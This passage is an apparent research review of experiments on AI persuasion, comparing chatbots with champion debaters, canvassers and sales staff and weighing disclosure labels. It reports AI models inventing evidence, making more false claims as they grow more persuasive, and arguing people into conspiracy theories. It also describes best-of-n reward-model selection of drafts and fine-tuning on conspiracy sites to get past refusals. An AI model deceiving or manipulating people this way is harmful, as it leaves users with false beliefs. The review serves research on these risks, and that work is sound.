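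| Elite debaters | 56 world-championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 debaters who also trained with a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 professionals with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who saw the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

The champion debaters were about 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople, but AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. Comparing the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment increases AI's lead to 6.0 points.

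Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human who was more persuasive than the AI. Within each class of persuader, people differed little once the researchers allowed for chance. The estimated standard deviation across individuals was about 0.7 points, so someone two standard deviations above their class average would be only about 1.4 points more persuasive.

The canvassers' result is perhaps the most surprising, because they persuade strangers for a living yet did no better than amateurs who had won an online tournament. Typed chat probably kept them from using much of their skill, since they couldn't use their voices or watch anyone's face. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and AI outperformed them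 by 6.0 points.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap, first by giving debaters a coaching tool. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They were also no faster than before, taking 110 seconds to write an average message of 59 words. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

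The researchers then made some of the AI persuaders write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Adding a delay was easy, but models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers recalculated the target every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M is the average so far and p is the share of conversations already collected, the target for the remaining messages is

(E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

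For example, if the goal was 51 words per message and the model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, its next target would be 42. By the end, the slowed AI was writing 55 words per message with a delay of 92 seconds.

The AI limited to human speed and length was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. The coached debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, so the limits removed the AI's whole lead over them.

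Hackenburg and colleagues think speed matters because it lets an AI make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Participants being persuaded rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less from it, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points. They also rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more humanlike than the fast version, but this didn't make up for its having less to say.

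Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims also tended to persuade better, with the average number of claims accounting for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship held among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion. If claims explained the entire gap between the fast and slow AI, each doubling would add roughly 2.6 points.

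This evidence is good but indirect. Slowing the AI changed the length, the timing and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The 89% figure is a correlation across only 13 groups. The evidence also doesn't explain why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also be impressed by the number of arguments itself.

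All claims together, true and false, predicted persuasion better than accurate claims alone. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether persuadees felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Some models were more accurate than the human groups on average, and others were far less accurate.

Liu and colleagues had proposed a different explanation for AI's advantage. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than their paid persuaders did, so they thought it might have won by sounding certain. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used such words less often than the humans did, and that adjusting for confident language didn't reduce AI's lead. Confidence may still have helped in the quiz, since models and tasks differ, but it can't explain the larger result.

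### Money for charity

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found a reason to doubt that AI's lead in changing opinions would extend to action. In their study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the information-heavy conversations that changed attitudes most were among the worst at getting people to sign a petition.

The fourth experiment in the head-to-head series therefore used different instructions and measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and asked them to raise money for the same charity. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against them and was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Each persuadee could then give away any part of a £1 bonus.

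Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The often-quoted ratio of "three times as effective" is much less certain than this difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give something (6 percentage points more than the canvassers), and those who gave also gave more.

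The people being persuaded rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about. They even found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings don't establish how the AI persuaded people, since someone who has just been convinced may rate their persuader highly on everything.

The stakes were also tiny, and persuadees were giving away money that the researchers had handed them minutes before. AppcoUK's real donors gave an average of about £36, and a request of that size could well meet more resistance. But the canvassers were making the same tiny request, for a charity they knew well, so low stakes alone don't explain why they lost.

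### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the persuadees again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies a second time, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Effect straight after | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

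After half a year, AI kept about a seventh of its effect and was still 1.5 points ahead of humans. The lasting effect suggests that persuadees weren't just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since few would remember to do so that much later. Psychologists have also found that opinions fade faster when people adopt them without much thought. AI's effect didn't fade faster than the humans' did, which is some evidence against the idea that AI only overwhelms people.

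But 1.9 points is very little, and the lower end of its confidence interval is 0.4. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in giving between those who had talked to the AI, those who had talked to a canvasser and the control group. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the follow-up, though people from the AI and human groups in the policy experiments were equally likely to respond to it.

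After a single conversation, AI's lead is therefore large that day but small months later. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would build the effect up again. The quiz experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because people followed Claude less as they got to know it. But Claude had argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and people might keep following an adviser that is usually honest.

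### Volunteers and strangers

The people being persuaded were paid volunteers, and many took part several times. AI's lead over human persuaders appeared in the volunteers' first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so it doesn't depend on practice with the format or on one type of person. It may not hold for people who would never volunteer.

Each human persuader was also a stranger to the persuadee. Much persuasion happens between people who know each other, such as a doctor and a patient or two old friends, and a short message from a trusted person can be more persuasive than a long one from anyone else. Experiments between strangers can't measure this advantage. The experts also came from only two professions. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better, although the small differences among the humans who took part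 make a large reversal unlikely in this format.

The people being persuaded didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so human and AI persuaders started with the same credibility. Outside an experiment, a law or company policy may require a chatbot to identify itself, and a canvasser can benefit from being visibly human. The trials show how well AI argues when people judge it only by its messages, but not how well it would do if they knew it was AI.

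### Whether speed is a fair advantage

AI won by writing more, faster. Whether this makes the contest unfair depends on what one wants to know.

Predictions of AI's effect on public debate should take its speed into account, because a campaign that uses a chatbot has no reason to make it wait a minute and a half before each reply. People can't match this speed through training, as the coached debaters found.

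The AI lost its lead when it was slowed down and had to be brief, and only tied with the debaters. The experiments so far therefore contain little sign that AI has a deeper understanding of how to change minds, or the social skills far beyond those of the best humans that Linch fears. The tie may understate what a brief AI could do, because the researchers had told the models to persuade with information, which suits long messages. A model that knew it had only 50 words might do better with another strategy.

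The rules also held the humans back in ways that real life wouldn't. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The researchers acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed the human persuaders. A campaign worker who hears the same objections all day would normally paste in prepared answers. That would let a person send 300 words at once and probably narrow the gap, though prepared text would fit each conversation less well than a reply written on the spot.

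Speech would change the contest even more, because the AI would lose most of its speed advantage. The debaters took 95 seconds, including reading time, over a typical message of 54 words, or about 34 words a minute. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so in 95 seconds a debater could say nearly 240 words, not far short of the AI's average message. A talking AI would have to keep to a pace that listeners could follow. It could still draw on more facts than almost any human, so it might keep part of its lead.

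### Phone calls and sales

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a 2024 safety report on a model that is now old, compares how persuasive humans and AI are in speech. More than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races listened to a recorded message or had a spoken conversation, with either a human or GPT-4o speaking. OpenAI then measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. The AI's recordings had 78% of the effect of the human ones, and its conversations had 65%. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was less than 1%. In OpenAI's text experiments, GPT-4o's articles and chats were more persuasive than professional articles in only three of twelve comparisons, so its voice alone doesn't explain its weaker results in speech.

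In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people discuss feminism aloud with a newer model, but did not compare it with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two earlier studies that give some reason to think speech and faces matter less than people suppose. One found political videos only slightly more persuasive than the same messages as text, and the other found no gain from adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations.

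The strongest evidence for a human advantage comes from debt collection. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender that randomly assigned some borrowers with late payments to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money, after adjusting for the timing of payments. Human callers then took over and closed most of the gap, but a difference of about 1 point remained a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also slightly more likely to miss later payments.

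On the first call that borrowers answered, the AI got a promise to pay 21 percentage points less often than human callers did, and borrowers more often broke the promises they made to it. The technology, which dates from around 2021, explains part of this. The AI's conversations were half a minute shorter than the humans', perhaps because it couldn't handle complications. Choi and colleagues suggest that people also feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed of breaking it, which better technology might not change. The charity experiment doesn't contradict this, because the people in it didn't know they were talking to a machine.

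How well AI persuades compared with people may depend a lot on whether the request is unwelcome. Choi and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, in which AI callers sold an attractive loan renewal as successfully as proficient human staff, as long as they didn't start by disclosing that they were AI.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, also in text, in which the maker of the sales chatbot Javo tested it against human chat staff. Twenty websites randomly assigned visitors either to Javo, which introduced itself as an AI, or to the site's usual staff. Of the visitors who started a conversation with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who started one with a human. The company has an interest in the result, and the people who chose to chat with an AI may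 have differed from those who chose to chat with a person. Even so, the result is much less favorable to AI than those of the contests over policy.

It may even overstate what an ordinary chatbot could do. Javo's developers had trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Across a wider set of 100 websites, its success rate with visitors who chatted was about a fifth higher than that of GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model using the same interface. This suggests that the general model would have done worse than the human staff. A shopper who is already looking at sofas needs little persuading and may care more about a quick answer on delivery than a long list of facts, so the skills that helped in the policy debates may matter less here.

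Javo's conversations cost 1.8% as much as the human ones. At that price, an employer could justify replacing its sales staff with a machine that sells only as well as they do, and the same reasoning applies to a political campaign. The fear that AI will concentrate influence among those who can deploy it therefore doesn't depend entirely on AI outperforming human experts.

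## What makes AI persuasive, and does it favour the truth?

Chatbots seem to change opinions mainly by giving people a lot of relevant information. The information doesn't have to be true, because people can rarely check it during a conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of the question. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the participant, to estimate how much each mattered. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average.

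| Change | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 |
| A second AI picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second AI picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
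| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

Conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

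Larger models were more persuasive, but the pattern was clear only among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way. Among commercial models, size barely predicted persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which probably took about five times as much computing power to train, moved them by 10.5. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not explained what it changed. It may have made the model more persuasive by accident while trying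 to make it more helpful.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained models to persuade on purpose. They first tried supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but imitating them had no clear effect. A reward model, which is a second AI that scores the first one's output, worked much better:

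1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, and recorded how persuaded each person was.
2. They used these to train another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuaded the person would end up.
3. In new conversations, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

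This procedure doesn't change the persuading model or what it writes, but participants see only the draft that the reward model rates highest. This raised the effect of one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were so similar. The researchers think a better version could achieve more. Theirs could choose only among drafts written under the same instructions, so it could not switch from a story to statistics.

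A smaller experiment got nearly the opposite result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Most of the texts came from versions of the same small Llama model at successive stages of training. The researchers first trained the model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused instructions to be more persuasive. They then fine-tuned it to imitate persuasive arguments, and this time that increased persuasion, by 0.3 standard deviations. The last stage, preference optimisation, trained the model to favour whichever of two arguments had persuaded people more, but it had no measurable further effect.

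The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Training on any competent arguments can greatly improve a model that has just been trained on conspiracy websites, whereas the models in the *Science* study could already hold a good conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues also took their pairs from the same collection of arguments that they had used for fine-tuning, so the last stage added little new information. They didn't preregister their study, and no participants had a conversation with the AI. The study still adds to the evidence that people with modest equipment can make a small model more persuasive, but it doesn't establish which method they should use.

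### Facts against personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that using personal data to tailor messages to each person made AI only slightly more persuasive, although many people had expected AI to persuade voters this way. They tested three methods: giving models a participant's initial rating and written reasons, training models on conversations that included such information, and giving the reward model details such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1 point.

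Some earlier studies found larger effects from personalisation. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 clearly outperformed humans only when it had facts about its opponent. Dalmiere and colleagues also cite four studies by Sandra Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's personalised messages were more influential than its generic ones. But when Dalmiere and colleagues gave GPT-4 each reader's profile and told it to persuade, its texts persuaded readers no more than neutral texts did.

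The small effect in the *Science* study measures what a file of personal data adds to a conversation in which the model can already respond to whatever the person types. A woman who opposes a new bypass because of the noise will probably say so in her first message, and the model can then discuss noise without any data on her age or how she votes. Responding to individuals may therefore matter a great deal even though profiling them in advance adds little, and it may partly explain why conversations persuade better than written messages. The researchers didn't test a chatbot that remembers months of someone's private messages, which would have far more personal information than any model in their study.

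### Facts against values, warmth and confidence

In every persuasive conversation, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the model one of eight instructions. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.3 points. An instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. The next-best instruction beat the simplest by 1.4 points. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simplest instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views and experiences.

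This doesn't prove that the techniques are weak, because a model may carry them out badly. Deep canvassing also takes time, and a model that uses three of its seven turns to ask questions has only four left to make its case. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that moral appeals compared better with factual arguments. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and had an AI tailor its arguments either to the information behind a person's claim or to the person's values. Both approaches reduced belief, with no significant difference between them. But the AI checked the person's claims in both groups, so the appeals to values may have added nothing to the effect of the facts.

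Models also tended to be more persuasive when instructions led them to make more fact-checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all conditions in the *Science* study, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models. The correlation across instructions is imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to almost perfect. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence could also affect persuasion by changing a model's tone and structure. In the later trials against human experts, the number of claims again predicted persuasion closely.

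Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, argue that good arguments only partly explain why AI is persuasive. They had three older models, including GPT-3.5, reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often in a phrase like the one in the paper's title. Far fewer of the successful human replies did. In 83% of cases, paid raters thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the poster's view than a human reply that had changed it. But the raters were guessing what would persuade someone else, and they may just have picked the more polished or agreeable text.

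Experiments that measured belief directly suggest that warmth matters less. The NZ Herald quotes David Rand on a follow-up in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. It worked just as well when he and his colleagues told it to give factual corrections "without the niceties". *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied such conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted in most of them. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, also attributes the effect of these dialogues mainly to their factual content. The trials against human experts found that confidence didn't explain AI's lead.

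The information account therefore explains AI persuasion better than rival accounts do, at least for opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that it explains actions such as signing petitions less well.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims in the *Science* study as accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops in accuracy. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate overall than the older version. Using the reward model lowered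 accuracy by about 2 points, while imitating successful conversations raised it by 5 points without changing how persuasive the models were.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. The persuasive effect rose from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.1, and the share that were inaccurate rose from 16% to 30%. A person talking to the most persuasive AI would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

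The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. After the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones didn't predict persuasion. One model was also no more persuasive when they told it to make up information than when they told it to use facts. This test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The AI Security Institute suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts. For example, a model that knows eight good facts about rail fares but has to produce twenty will make up the rest or get them wrong.

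Chatbots also mix facts and errors when they argue about elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots shifted voters' preferences mainly with facts and evidence, but some of their claims were wrong. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

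### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can spread the truth comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Psychologists had often explained conspiracy beliefs as meeting needs such as certainty or control, and expected facts to make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought earlier corrections had failed because they were too general to answer each believer's own reasons.

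Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence that convinced them. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, lasting about eight minutes, in which the model tried to refute the reasons they had given. The control group discussed something neutral instead. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, and the researchers found no sign of the effect fading over the next two months. As first published, the difference from the control group was 16.8 points in one experiment and 12.3 in the other. The AI also reduced belief among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though by less. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell slightly.

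Those exact figures need some caution. In June 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a formal warning to readers that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the reduction is still about 20% and still present after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments, so the main finding looks secure.

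*Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that AI can also counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging. Costello, Rabb and colleagues began testing this on believers within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

AI may be persuasive partly because people trust it. In the 2024 study, people who already trusted AI changed their minds more. But Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method still works when people think the AI is human, so trust in machines can't be the whole explanation.

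### Talking people into them

An AI that can argue people out of a false belief might succeed because the belief is false, or because it can argue well for anything. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, they allowed the AI to invent evidence. About 91% of the theories were false, according to an automated check. After the conversation, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy learned that the AI might have lied, and a second AI corrected its false claims.

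| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The truth had no consistent advantage. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That certainty rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, then fell to 10% after a correction.

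People also liked the AI that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 for people who talked to the debunking AI. The difference is small, and in the second experiment it was too small to be sure of. It may also have arisen because participants had chosen theories they half believed, and only the debunking AI had to contradict them. The more worrying result is that talking to an AI that was free to lie increased people's trust in AI at all.

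Some results favour the truth. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Corrections left people believing less than they had at the start. But the AI correcting them had the full transcript and knew that the first AI had been free to lie, which a friend or fact-checker wouldn't normally know.

The most encouraging result is that debunking a conspiracy theory changed what people said they would post publicly more than promoting one did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, the share who would post in its favour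 rose by only about 9 points, even though private belief moved by more than 20. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. However, nobody actually posted anything, and a false belief can affect people's decisions even if they never mention it online.

### An instruction to tell the truth

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracies, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and its persuasive effect fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Its effect when debunking them barely changed, at 11.0 points, presumably because most of its debunking claims were already true.

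The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the conspiracy at all. It often started by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, the model argued for the conspiracy and raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect, so a truthful model that stuck to the task was still fairly good at misleading people. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model abandoning its task.

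A model could mislead people by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, it can point out that a government agency once ran secret experiments on the public, as several have, and let the listener conclude that the agency is running one now. Across the study's first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy raised belief in it by about 11 points.

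The behaviour of newer models is consistent with this. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to increase it. Only 4% of its claims were false. The other three models in the fourth experiment complied readily, and 89% of Gemini's claims for conspiracies were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 41% of Claude's. Claude was still at least as persuasive as the other two, so making more false claims doesn't seem to be enough to make a model more persuasive.

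### What a listener can check

It is still unclear whether people follow the AI's arguments or are impressed by how many there are, though the two-month effect on conspiracy beliefs suggests that people do think about the arguments. A direct test would compare how well a few relevant facts and a long list of irrelevant ones persuade people.

Even careful thought offers limited protection. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that her council spent £4 million on consultants last year while closing two libraries. She can judge whether this is a good reason to vote against the council, but she would have to look up the figure to know whether it is right. The AI in the expert trials made a claim about every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check each one. There is also some evidence that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

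AI persuades mainly with information, which is still good news. People seem to respond to reasons rather than to psychological tricks that only a machine could discover, and they change their minds again when they get better reasons. An honest AI can therefore correct false beliefs that many psychologists thought were almost immune to evidence.

But responding to reasons leads people towards the truth only if the reasons are true and fairly chosen. In ordinary debate, people rely on opponents, journalists and their own knowledge to expose false claims. A private conversation with a chatbot has no opponent, and nobody else may ever see what the chatbot said. The listener could catch invented evidence by looking up each claim, but to catch a misleading selection of true facts, they would also need to know what the chatbot had left out.

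## Does it matter whether people know they are talking to an AI?

People seem to find an argument about as convincing whether they think an AI or a human wrote it, and in some conversations they yield more when they think they're talking to an AI. Knowing matters more when the persuader asks people to buy something or make a promise, or supports its case with an invented life story. But people often can't tell, because current models can pass as human in short text chats, and many don't reliably disclose that they are AI when asked.

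### Three rival predictions

The most obvious prediction is that learning an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive, because people distrust machines. But people may also think of machines as expert or neutral, with no votes to win or commission to earn, which would make the message more persuasive. Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, proposes a third possibility, that people resist an AI less because they see little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. This should help an AI only in conversation, since people can't argue with a static message whoever wrote it.

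The evidence that people distrust AI comes largely from asking them what they think of AI-written text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people liked vaccine messages less when they were labeled as coming from an AI instead of a health authority. In another, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI. In a third, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent, but they rated the advice itself no lower and were just as willing to use or share it. Such ratings are weak evidence about persuasion, because someone can disapprove of a source and still accept its point.

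### The same message under different labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. The text was the same in every group.

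Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. This is a raw change with no control group, but comparing the labels doesn't require one.

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| AI label against human label, among people who believed the label | −1.8 | −3.7 to 0.1 |
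| AI label against no label | 0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the second comes close. The experiment wasn't large enough to rule out a modest penalty. Gallegos and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of 3 points, and the first row is compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points, or 30% of the message's effect. Older participants were an exception, as messages with the AI label persuaded them about 3 points less than messages with the human label.

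The last row is the most relevant to a labelling law, because human-written text would normally carry no label. But only 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, while 31% thought an AI had and the rest were unsure. The AI label may have changed little partly because many readers already suspected that an AI had written the message.

Calling both the AI and the human author experts could also have hidden an effect, since distrust of machines and respect for expertise might have cancelled out. GPT-4o's messages relied on evidence, which readers can consider without caring who collected it. Gallegos and colleagues think an AI label could make messages less persuasive if AI wrote more personal, human-sounding appeals.

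### When people can answer back

In Tomaino's experiments, participants chatted about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI chatbot and others to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote the replies for both groups and always argued against the participant's starting position. People who thought their partner was an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed less openly, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view.

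Tomaino suggests that arguing strengthens people's beliefs by making them think of reasons for what they already believe. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its advantage over the supposed human when participants received a message they couldn't answer. This fits Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, which found no clear effect of labels.

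These tests make the explanation more convincing, because the researchers changed people's expectations and goals instead of just observing who argued. But they don't rule out every alternative. Telling someone that an AI is open to persuasion might also make it seem less sure of its facts. Researchers can use the same model in both groups, but the conversations will still differ because the model responds to what each person writes. Someone who raises fewer objections will read fewer rebuttals and perhaps a smoother case for the other side.

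However, introducing an AI as a human expert made no significant difference in conversations about conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. Participants in Costello and colleagues' original dialogues knew they were talking to an AI, so Boissin, Costello and colleagues repeated the approach with 955 people who held such beliefs. They randomly introduced the same model as an AI tool or a human expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a humanlike conversational tone. People became less confident in their beliefs in every group, and the tone made no significant difference either.

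This is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines because they are machines. It also fits poorly with Tomaino's findings, since these participants could argue back. One possible explanation is that Tomaino's participants thought they were disagreeing with an equal, who might be persuaded, whereas an expert could seem almost as hard to persuade as an AI. The subject may also matter, since people can always find another reason to like morning exercise but may run out of evidence that the moon landings were staged.

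The experiments therefore don't show that people generally distrust AI arguments or generally defer to them. When people are more persuaded by a source they believe is an AI, the best-supported explanation is that they argue against it less. This advantage may be limited to questions of taste and to comparisons with an ordinary person.

All these participants had agreed to take part, but distrust may have most of its effect before an argument begins. In Xueming Luo and colleagues' 2019 experiment with loan renewals, customers bought about 80% less often when the AI caller disclosed at the start that it was a machine. They were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Borrowers in the debt collection study also broke more of the promises they made to AI callers. Paid volunteers will usually hear a chatbot out, so labelling experiments can easily miss how people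 protect themselves by ending the conversation.

### How well AI passes as human

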